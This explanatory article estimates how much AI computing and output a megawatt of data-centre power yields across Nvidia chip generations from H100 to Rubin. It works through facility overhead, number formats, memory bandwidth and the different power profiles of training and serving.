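# How much AI capability a megawatt delivers: training and serving across chip generations

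## What does capability per unit of power mean?

Capability per unit of power is the amount of useful AI work a data centre gets from each watt. An AI data centre houses thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. The grid connection or on-site power plant limits how much electricity the data centre can draw. Within that limit, the operator can train a new model or run a finished one, on this year's chips or on chips several years old, and the output per megawatt differs greatly between these cases. The Uptime Institute warned in *The problem with energy per token* (2026) that operators can learn little about useful work from power consumption alone, because the same cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how people configure and use it.

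### Watts and joules

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy is measured in joules, and one watt is one joule per second. A 1,000-watt heater uses 3,000 joules in three seconds, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for five minutes. A site's grid connection limits how much power it can draw. Energy use is usually given in watt-hours (one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts the energy for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message at about 0.6 watt-hours (2,160 joules), including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A megawatt is a million joules per second, enough for about 460 such replies per second.

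Operators with a fixed power supply care about throughput per watt, that is, work per second for each watt. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, show that this is energy efficiency under another name:

throughput ÷ power = (work ÷ time) ÷ (energy ÷ time) = work ÷ energy

When work is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, tokens per second per watt is the inverse of joules per token, because a watt is one joule per second. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on one Nvidia B200 chip. In ordinary conversation, the chip used 0.151 joules per token at best, which is 6.6 tokens per second per watt. On graduate-level science questions, with long written-out reasoning, it used 0.312 joules per token, which is 3.2 tokens per second per watt. With the same chip and model, a megawatt of chip power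 would have produced about half as many tokens per second on the science questions as in conversation.

The identity holds only when both sides cover the same equipment and the same actual power draw. Chung and colleagues metered only the GPUs. In *Tokens per megawatt*, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis divide by provisioned utility power, which is the capacity reserved for a site, including cooling and power delivery. Their figure helps a planner decide what to install behind a given grid connection, but because it is based on reserved capacity, inverting it does not give measured energy per token.

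### How a model uses a chip

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that a chip multiplies with the model's input. Training runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each portion. The unit of this arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. According to Ostrovsky, recent frontier training runs take around 10²⁶ FLOP on hundreds of thousands of chips. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. A chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one training run involves as much arithmetic as about a trillion replies. Developers also use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, so the power that goes into training a model includes much more than that run.

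When serving a request, a model first reads the whole input at once (prefill), then generates the output one token at a time (decode). A request for a one-line verdict on a long contract uses mostly prefill, while a request for a short story uses mostly decode. Prefill draws high power briefly, and decode draws less power over many steps (*The Cost of Context*, 2026). Decode can therefore use more energy despite drawing less power, and Chung and colleagues attribute most of the energy of serving language models to it.

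During decode, the model reads a stored record of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, so that it does not have to process them again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, uses an older model, LLaMA 2 13B, as an example. The model's parameters take up 26 gigabytes of memory and the KV cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such conversations need more memory than the parameters.

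Operators save energy by processing requests together in batches. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, but with a batch of a hundred requests it can use the same fetch for all of them. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, though each token takes longer to arrive. KV caches limit the batch size because each request's cache takes up memory. In their Qwen test, the chip could hold 512 conversations at once but only 128 of the long science problems, which accounts for much of the gap between 0.151 and 0.312 joules.

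Precision is the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. With fewer bits, a chip moves less data and can usually do more operations per second, but it rounds more coarsely. LLaMA 2 13B would shrink from 26 gigabytes to about 13 in an 8-bit format. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found that FP8 versions supplied by the models' developers used roughly a quarter less GPU energy with no measurable change in overall score.

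Many current models also use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active for each token. The chips must still hold all 1.6 trillion in memory, but the design can save a lot of energy. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a conventional model of about the same total size.

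### The chain from site power to capability

Four quantities connect a site's electricity to the arithmetic that its models actually need:

site power ÷ facility overhead × peak FLOP/s per chip watt × utilisation = useful FLOP/s

Facility overhead is total site power divided by the power of the accelerators alone. It accounts for cooling, networking, other server components and losses in power conversion. Epoch AI puts it at about 2.4 for a site full of recent Nvidia servers at peak load. Peak FLOP/s per chip watt is the maximum speed on the chip's data sheet divided by its rated power, which is the power the chip is designed to sustain. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed used for arithmetic the model requires. The rest is lost while chips wait for memory, for each other or for requests to arrive.

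A hypothetical 100-megawatt site with an overhead factor of 2.5 has 40 megawatts for its chips. If the chips perform 3 trillion FLOP/s per watt, the site's peak is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it delivers 4.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days. If the operator serves a chatbot instead, utilisation falls to 10%, and each reply takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, the site can answer 120,000 messages per second.

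After useful FLOP/s, the chain from power to capability splits into serving and training. In serving, each token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, not counting the work of reading the KV cache. A model with 49 billion active parameters thus needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a thousand-token reply needs about 10¹⁴, in line with Ostrovsky's figure. In training, the operations go into a model whose quality also depends on its data and training method. Because serving determines how many answers a site can give, while training determines how good every later answer can be at any site, no single number for capability per megawatt can cover both.

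A new chip generation raises peak FLOP/s per watt and also affects utilisation by changing the capacity and speed of the chip's memory. The workload mostly affects utilisation. Training and prefill keep the arithmetic units busy, whereas decode performs few operations for each byte it reads and often leaves them idle. Software affects utilisation through batching and scheduling, but the choice of model and precision also changes the energy each token takes, and the way a model reasons changes how many tokens it uses per task. These factors multiply, so a chip with twice the peak FLOP/s per watt delivers no extra capability per watt if its utilisation is half as high.

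### Peak operations, tokens and finished tasks

Claims about efficiency often mix up three different outputs. Peak FLOP/s is the easiest to obtain, since data sheets list it. Epoch AI converts it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Its *Methodology* counts 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's page on a Google site in Nebraska, *Google Omaha* (2026), estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, the power that goes to computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow 1.7-fold and peak computing 4.5-fold. These figures don't show how many more tokens Google would get from the site, because H100-equivalents don't account for utilisation.

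Tokens are closer to what users receive, but they are a poor common unit. Providers divide text into tokens differently, and a token count does not measure the arithmetic or energy used, according to *DISCERN* (2026). Yang and Armour measured 86 open models on seven benchmarks, with the chips fully loaded, and compared energy use with the number of tokens generated. Ranking models by token count put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two of Google's Gemma models generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same chip, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

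What a user wants in the end is a finished task. At Texas A&M University, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models working as agents, that is, calling tools and revising their own work over many steps. An automatic check decided whether each of 29 tasks had succeeded. The group splits the energy as follows:

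energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × (total energy ÷ energy of model calls)

On a database query that summarised sales by customer segment, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token than the 8-bit version but needed 59% more tokens to finish. The last factor was slightly in its favour, at 0.94 times the 8-bit value. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.29, so the 4-bit version used 29% more energy per task. Both versions succeeded on all ten attempts, so the extra tokens came entirely from longer attempts. When some attempts fail, their energy has to be counted towards the successes. An agent that succeeds half the time averages one failed attempt per success, and an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time averages three. Abkin and colleagues used older Nvidia A100 chips in a local set-up, so their percentages may not apply to a large data centre.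 The formula still applies there, because it only multiplies and divides the same totals.

Such comparisons mean little unless quality is held fixed. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, Yang and Armour found that the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and the hardware. Switching on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning first, multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average, and the gain in score varied a lot between model families. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) combines score and energy into accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule. Yang and Armour keep them separate because a ratio can reward a model that uses very little energy but is often wrong. Their approach is safer for a forecaster, because many low-energy wrong answers to a hard problem cannot substitute for a right one.

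### Why forecasters watch power

Electricity supply takes years to expand. US power projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had joined the queue for a grid connection a median of 4.8 years earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*, summarising an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, gives lead times of two or three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. The insurance broker Howden says data-centre power demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, as Arshad (2026) reported in *A 'mismatch in timing'*. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

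None of this makes power a hard limit for the industry. Ostrovsky expects US supply to keep up, because electricity costs little compared with chips, and companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Long queues are therefore better evidence of how long a particular site will wait for a grid connection than of how much power a determined company can obtain in total.

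Power is also hard to hide. A large AI site needs a substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment that usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images, converts them into cooling capacity, and checks the result against building and air-quality permits. It reckons four out of five of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The chips inside are harder to identify. Where nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips each company owns, and assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale.

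## How much computing does a megawatt hold on each chip generation?

A megawatt of site power can run about 585 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 293 GB300s or 178 Rubins, the generation that entered production in 2026. These counts assume that every chip draws its rated power and that the site as a whole draws 2.44 times that much, the overhead Epoch AI estimates for recent Nvidia systems. Each newer chip is much faster, so the combined peak at FP8 still rises, from 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the H100s to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for the GB300s and 3.1 × 10¹⁸ for the Rubins. At BF16 the peaks are 0.58, 0.73 and 0.71 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so an operator who needs 16-bit arithmetic gets only about a quarter more from a megawatt of Rubins than from a megawatt of H100s.

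### Chip specifications

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200, GB200 and GB300 belong to its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia sells the H100, H200 and B200 in servers of eight chips, and the GB200, GB300 and Rubin in racks of 72 chips connected by a fast network. The Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's preliminary data sheet of June 2026. The others come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and its pages on single chips (*NVIDIA H100 SXM*, *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, *NVIDIA B200*, *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* and the GB200 page).

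| Chip | Rated power (W) | BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP4 (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 8 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 | 8 |
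| Rubin | 1,800 or 2,300 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |

Dividing by rated power gives:

| Chip | BF16 (trillion FLOP/s per W) | FP8 (trillion FLOP/s per W) | FP4 (trillion FLOP/s per W) | Memory (GB per kW) | Bandwidth (TB/s per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.41 | 2.83 | – | 114 | 4.8 |
| H200 | 1.41 | 2.83 | – | 201 | 6.9 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9.0 | 180 | 8.0 |
| GB200 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.3 | 155 | 6.7 |
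| GB300 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.7 | 199 | 5.7 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.22 | 9.72 | 19.4 | 160 | 12.2 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.74 | 7.61 | 15.2 | 125 | 9.6 |

Rubin has two rows because its rated power is uncertain. Nvidia's data sheet uses 1,800 watts per chip in its comparisons for a four-chip version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. The two numbers may describe two settings of the same chip. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* puts a 72-chip rack at about 190 kilowatts in its most efficient setting and 230 in its fastest, a difference of roughly 550 watts per chip. Peak speeds presumably need the fastest setting, so 2,300 watts is the safer divisor, and the calculations below use it unless otherwise noted. The bandwidth is also uncertain, since Nvidia's product page gives 19.2 terabytes per second and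 its data sheet gives 22.

All the arithmetic speeds in the tables are dense, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises sparse speeds, which assume the chip skips two of every four values. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Nvidia first offered this for model weights on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, but nobody used it because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. Rubin drops values while the model is running, which requires no retraining. Nvidia had published no accuracy data for the new method when Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July 2026. At the Hot Chips conference the following month, it showed sparse results close to the dense ones on a set of benchmarks, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

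Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s at FP4 is sparse, and the dense figure is 30% lower. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure can show a large gain between generations where there is none. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) lists a sparse figure of 10,000 trillion FLOP/s at FP8 for the chip in the GB300 but a dense figure of 4,500 for the B200. The GB300 chip's dense figure is 5,000.

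### Same format, smaller format

Between the H100 and the GB300, peak FLOP/s per watt rose 1.26-fold at both BF16 and FP8. The much larger gains in Nvidia's marketing compare different formats. An operator who moves from FP8 on an H100 to FP4 on a GB300 gets 3.8 times the peak per watt:

1.26 (same format, newer chip) × 3.0 (FP8 to FP4 on the newer chip) = 3.8

The same move to Rubin gives a 5.4-fold gain (2.7 × 2.0), or 6.9-fold at the lower power rating. Comparing Rubin's FP4 with the H100's BF16 would give 10.8-fold, although BF16 performance per watt rose only 1.23-fold between the two chips.

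For Rubin, even the gain at constant precision depends on the format. Earlier chips ran FP8 twice as fast as BF16, but Rubin runs FP8 4.4 times as fast as BF16 because Nvidia devoted most of the chip's arithmetic capacity to 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Nvidia made a similar choice with the GB300, which is 50% faster than the GB200 at FP4 but slower in some formats used for scientific computing, and draws 200 watts more. FP4 speed per watt rose by 29%, while FP8 and BF16 speed per watt fell by 14%. A megawatt of GB200s therefore provides more peak FP8 arithmetic for training than a megawatt of GB300s, although the GB300 has 50% more memory.

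A smaller number format is a real gain only if the model still performs well. Tom's Hardware reports that, in Nvidia's internal tests, results in its 4-bit format generally stayed within 1% of those at FP8. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in that format on 200 billion tokens did about as well as one trained at BF16. These results are encouraging for serving, where an operator can test the 4-bit version before switching, but they are weaker evidence for frontier training runs, which are far larger.

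Epoch AI adjusts for the change in number format by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an FP4 operation counts as half an FP8 operation. With each chip in its best format, the H100 reaches 23 trillion bit-operations per second per watt, the GB300 43 trillion (1.9 times the H100's figure) and Rubin 61 trillion (2.7 times). These gains are roughly midway between those in the BF16 comparison and the marketing one. The weighting is a convention, however. The faster format fully benefits a model that works just as well at 4 bits but doesn't help one that needs 16.

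### Memory has lagged behind arithmetic

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has grown more slowly than peak arithmetic speed. From the H100 to the GB300, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, while peak FLOP/s in each chip's fastest format rose 7.6-fold. Per watt, the increases were 1.2-fold and 3.8-fold. The gap was smaller for AMD's chips. From the MI300X to the MI355X, bandwidth rose 1.5-fold and FP8 speed 1.9-fold, according to SemiAnalysis.

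The ratio of peak compute to memory bandwidth is the number of operations a chip must perform per byte it reads to run at full speed. It is 591 for an H100 in FP8 and 1,875 for a GB300 in FP4. The smaller format offsets part of this increase. An FP4 number takes half a byte and an FP8 number takes a full one, so the operations needed per number rise from 591 to 938. A workload that does little arithmetic with each number will therefore leave a larger share of peak compute unused on a GB300 than on an H100.

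Two chips go against the trend. The H200 has the same rated power and arithmetic speed as the H100, but 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory. Rubin has 2.75 times the bandwidth of the GB300 and 2.3 times its FP4 speed, which slightly narrows the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth in that format. At FP8 the gap widens, because speed rose 3.5-fold. Rubin's memory capacity has barely changed and each chip draws more power, so a megawatt of Rubin chips has about 37% less memory than a megawatt of GB300s, which leaves less room for the KV caches of long conversations.

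### Long-run trends

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (October 2024) compares the peak 16-bit FLOP/s per watt of the most efficient GPUs and TPUs. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. The leaders at the time were Meta's MTIA chip, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at up to 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI expected that Blackwell might do better still, depending on its power consumption.

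Blackwell's B200, at 2.25 trillion, is only 7% ahead of the MTIA. Nvidia was selling H100s by early 2023, and three years of 40% annual growth would have multiplied their efficiency by 2.7. At BF16, the B200 reached 1.6 times the H100's figure, and Rubin reaches 1.2 to 1.6 times, depending on its power rating. At FP8, Rubin reaches 2.7 to 3.4 times. Nvidia's chips have therefore kept up with the trend only for developers who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Extending the 40% trend at 16 bits will overestimate the efficiency of recent Nvidia hardware, though another company's chip could still be on trend.

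*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. It fits an efficiency trend to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit computation when they first started up. Efficiency here means a whole system's theoretical peak performance divided by the power its data centre needs at full load, including cooling and networking. It grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), so the same computing needed about 25% less power each year.

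Nearly all of the gain came with new chips, according to Pilz and colleagues, but their method partly assumes this result. When an owner had not reported a system's power, they estimated it from the number and type of chips, using a fixed ratio of chip power to total computing equipment power. Those estimates therefore could not reflect savings in processors or network switches. For cooling and power conversion, they used industry averages, which improved by less than 5% a year.

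The trend is also a poor guide to the efficiency gain between any two systems. In January 2019 the fastest system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips that needed 13 megawatts. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and an estimated 300 megawatts. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance on 23 times the power, so it was a little more than twice as efficient. At the trend's rate of 1.34 times a year, efficiency would have risen almost sixfold in those six years. If Colossus is close to the fitted line, Summit must have been far more efficient than other leading systems of its day.

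The performance of leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year while their power requirements doubled each year, so companies got most of their extra computing by using more electricity rather than by improving efficiency.

### From the chip to the site

Epoch AI breaks down the facility overhead for GB200 systems at peak load as follows:

1.53 (rest of the server) × 1.14 (other computing equipment) × 1.4 (cooling and losses) = 2.44

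The first factor covers the processors, storage and internal network of each server, and Epoch AI calculated it from Nvidia's rack specifications. The second covers switches between servers and the machines that manage them, and comes from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 cluster. The third is the ratio of total site power to the power of all computing equipment. Epoch AI averaged the Uptime Institute's 1.44 for data centres above 30 megawatts and SemiAnalysis's 1.35 for AI sites. It uses the ratio at full load, which can differ from the yearly averages operators usually publish.

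Of every 100 watts that enter such a site, about 41 go to the GPUs, 22 to the rest of the servers, 9 to other computing equipment, and 29 to cooling, lighting and conversion losses (the total is 101 because of rounding). A GB200 rated at 1,200 watts therefore needs about 2.9 kilowatts of site power. Real sites vary, partly because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

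SemiAnalysis has lower figures. Its all-in power, which includes the host processor, network cards and a share of the cooling, is 1.37 kilowatts for an H100, 1.87 for a GB200 and 2.12 for a GB300. The overhead falls from 1.96 times rated power for the H100 to 1.51 times for the GB300. For the GB200, the all-in figure is barely higher than Epoch AI's figure for the server alone. The next table therefore uses both sources for the H100 and GB300. For Rubin, it pairs Epoch AI's overhead with Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips.

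| Chip and basis | Site power per chip (kW) | Chips per MW | BF16 (10¹⁸ FLOP/s per MW) | FP8 (10¹⁸ FLOP/s per MW) | FP4 (10¹⁸ FLOP/s per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Epoch AI overhead | 1.71 | 585 | 0.58 | 1.16 | – |
| H100, SemiAnalysis all-in power | 1.37 | 730 | 0.72 | 1.44 | – |
| GB300, Epoch AI overhead | 3.42 | 293 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 4.4 |
| GB300, SemiAnalysis all-in power | 2.12 | 472 | 1.18 | 2.36 | 7.1 |
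| Rubin at 2,300 W, Epoch AI overhead | 5.61 | 178 | 0.71 | 3.12 | 6.2 |
| Rubin, Nvidia's 100 MW plan | 2.50 | 400 | 1.60 | 7.00 | 14.0 |

The choice of basis changes the result by about a quarter for the H100, 60% for the GB300, and more than a factor of two for Rubin. The difference for Rubin is as large as the FP8 gain from the GB300 to Rubin on Epoch AI's basis. Comparisons between generations should use a single basis. Rubin has 2.7 times the H100's FP8 peak per megawatt on Epoch AI's basis, but the advantage appears to be sixfold if Nvidia's plan for Rubin is compared with Epoch AI's basis for the H100.

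Colossus provides a rough check on the two H100 figures. Its estimated total of 300 megawatts works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which falls between them. Summit used about 0.47 kilowatts per V100, or 2,100 chips per megawatt. Each generation since then has delivered more computing and used more power per chip, so a chip count means little without the chip type.

Epoch AI derived its overhead multiplier of 2.44 from the GB200, and other chips will have somewhat different overheads. Nvidia's planning figure for a Rubin rack in its fastest setting is 227 kilowatts, or 3.15 kilowatts per chip. Applying only Epoch AI's second and third factors to that figure gives 199 chips per megawatt instead of 178. The third factor could be lower in a site built to use Rubin's 45°C cooling water, which outside air can often cool without a chiller. Ibarra and colleagues still use the same cooling overhead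 for all liquid-cooled chips, because most operators design their data centres to house several kinds of system.

### Power reserved and power drawn

Nvidia's plan fits so many chips into 100 megawatts because it does not reserve the maximum power for each chip. The power an operator reserves for a rack (provisioned power) is usually higher than the power the rack draws. Nvidia defines rated power as a level for planning cooling and electrical equipment, "not a prediction of observed workload power". Operators traditionally reserve enough for each rack's worst case, but racks rarely all peak together, so some capacity that other racks could use stays idle. In Nvidia's worked example, fixed reservations leave 170 kilowatts of a 540-kilowatt budget unused, enough for another rack.

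Nvidia says MaxLPS, its combination of site design and software, can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. The software measures the power that each chip and rack draws, finds unused allocations, and raises the limits of other racks while keeping the group within its total. A rack with a backlog of requests can then use an idle rack's share. Operators still have to build the wiring and cooling at each rack for its maximum power draw, because any rack may reach it.

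Shifting power between racks supplies only part of the 40%. Nvidia says the full gain also requires a site designed for 45°C cooling, so that chillers use less of the grid power. The savings depend on climate, since a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. Power smoothing helps too. In training, thousands of chips perform the same steps at the same moment, so their power use rises and falls together. Capacitors in the Rubin rack absorb part of these swings and lower the rack's peak power by 13% during training, according to ServeTheHome. Nvidia says energy storage in the GB300's power supplies can cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

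The 40,000-chip plan relies heavily on chips staying below their maximum power. The chips would fill 556 racks. Excluding cooling, the racks could draw 126 megawatts at 227 kilowatts each, and would need about 106 megawatts even in the efficient setting. The site would exceed its grid connection at full load, so the software has to limit the total draw. If the plan includes the whole 40% gain, ordinary provisioning would fit about 28,600 chips, and using Epoch AI's overhead would fit 17,800. Knowing only that a 100-megawatt site will use Rubin chips therefore leaves their number uncertain by more than a factor of two, and how busy they are adds further uncertainty.

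For now, Nvidia's figure is a design target. In *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026), Tom's Hardware describes the computing totals for the 100-megawatt site as estimates and expects real workloads to achieve significantly less. Nvidia still classes the power-shifting software as a developer preview and tells customers not to use it in production outside authorised collaborations. Its pilot programme tests whether four GB200 or GB300 racks can deliver more serving output than three within the same power limit. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less room for sharing power, because chips used for training need more of it.

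Even where 40% more chips fit, they may not produce 40% more output. The power budget is the same, so each chip gets about 29% less power on average. How much output each chip loses depends on how much of its old allocation it was using. If a third was unused, it loses little. If the chips were already running near the limit, the operator has to slow them down. Output then falls by a smaller percentage than power, because chips are usually more efficient below their maximum speed. For the 1,000-watt B200, Nvidia reports power savings of up to 15% for a performance loss of at most 3%. It says that using the saved power for additional chips raises a site's total throughput by up to 13%.

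## Why do training and serving use power differently?

Training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating text often leaves them idle as the chip reads from memory. Serving also involves reading the prompt, which loads a chip in almost the same way as training does. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between these two phases of serving in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a 600-watt version of the H200 and gave it four prompts of 2,048 tokens. The chip drew about 559 watts when it read the prompts and produced one token for each, and averaged 273 watts when it went on to generate 128 tokens for each.

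### Operations per token

Running a token through the model (the forward pass) takes two operations per active parameter, in prefill and decode alike. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. In every layer, the chip calculates a correction for the layer's own parameters and an error signal for the layer before it. Each calculation takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives:

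2 (forward pass) + 2 (corrections) + 2 (error signal) = 6 FLOP per active parameter per token

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In a model with an internal width of 8,192 numbers, attention needs as much arithmetic as everything else once the context reaches about 65,000 tokens. For shorter texts, the rule works well. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, three times as much as generating a token.

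### Operations per byte

Chip time also depends on how much data the chip has to move. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it reads from memory. To generate one token for a single request with BF16 parameters, the chip reads two bytes per parameter and performs two operations, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. With a batch of B requests, it reads the parameters once and uses them B times:

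2B operations ÷ 2 bytes = B FLOP per byte

An H100 can perform 989 trillion BF16 FLOP per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it needs 295 FLOP per byte to reach full arithmetic speed. Below that ratio, memory bandwidth limits it. Serving a single request takes at most one FLOP per byte, which uses at most 1/295 of the chip's arithmetic capacity, about 0.3%. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token, but in the time an H100 takes to generate one token for that request, it could train on about 98 tokens (295 ÷ 3) at full arithmetic speed.

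A smaller number format does not lower the required batch if the chip's speed rises in proportion. At FP8, an H100 reads half as many bytes per parameter but also computes twice as fast, so it still needs 295 requests. The specifications in the previous section give these batch sizes:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 295 | 295 | – |
| H200 | 206 | 206 | – |
| B200 | 281 | 281 | 281 |
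| GB300 | 313 | 313 | 469 |
| Rubin (22 TB/s) | 182 | 398 | 398 |

Training easily passes these thresholds because developers process millions of tokens before each parameter update. Prefill can pass them with a single prompt of a few hundred tokens, since the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. Decode produces only one token per request in each step, so an H100 would have to serve about 295 requests at once to reach its threshold.

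*How To Scale Your Model* checks the rule on an older Google chip, the TPU v5e, which has a threshold of 240 tokens. The time for one layer of a small model barely rose until the batch reached about that size, then grew in proportion to the batch. In practice the change is less abrupt, because chips cannot perfectly overlap reading and computing. The formula is also too optimistic at very small batches. According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), the main limit on an H100 serving one request is the time needed to launch the many small operations in each layer.

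### Why the KV cache gains nothing from batching

All requests in a batch use the same parameters, but each has its own KV cache. Adding a second request of the same length therefore doubles both the cache data the chip reads and the arithmetic it performs on that data. In the simplest form of attention, the chip performs two floating-point operations for each two-byte number in the cache, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte, whatever the batch size.

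Most current models improve on this by having several attention heads, which are parallel units that each detect different relations between tokens, share one cache entry. In Llama 3 70B, eight heads share each entry, which raises the intensity to 8 FLOP per byte. The H100's threshold is still 37 times higher.

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates when reading the caches moves more data than reading the parameters. Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of BF16 parameters, and each token of context adds 328 kilobytes of cache. The caches match the parameters in size at about 427,000 cached tokens, which could be one very long request, 32 requests of 13,400 tokens or 256 requests of 1,700 tokens. A batch of 295 requests would be enough to make compute the limit if only the parameters had to be read, but at that batch size the caches outgrow the parameters once contexts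 exceed 1,400 tokens. At 128,000 tokens of context, the whole decode step performs at most 11.3 FLOP per byte read, however large the batch.

Singh derived these figures from specifications rather than measurements, but a separate analysis gives similar results. *HiKV* (2026) used a modelling tool to break down memory traffic for the smaller Llama 3 8B in long conversations. The cache's share of that traffic rose from about 20% with one request to over 90% with 64. Singh's formula gives 20% and 94% for a context of about 31,000 tokens.

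Larger batches therefore bring diminishing gains. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of LLaMA 2 13B running on eight TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. Increasing the batch from 16 to 240 requests would raise the theoretical maximum from 788 to only 964 tokens per second, and would need about 1,630 gigabytes of memory, but the eight chips have 128 in total. If the cache were a fifth of the size, 64 requests would fit and the theoretical maximum would be 3,757 tokens per second.

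### Why mixture of experts needs larger batches

A mixture of experts uses only a few blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token, which spreads the batch thinly:

tokens per expert = batch size × active experts ÷ total experts

DeepSeek-V3.2 activates 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token. *FORGE* (2026) points out that a batch of 32 requests therefore gives each expert one token on average, so the chip uses an expert's parameters only once each time it reads them. Reaching 295 tokens per expert would take a batch of about 9,400 requests.

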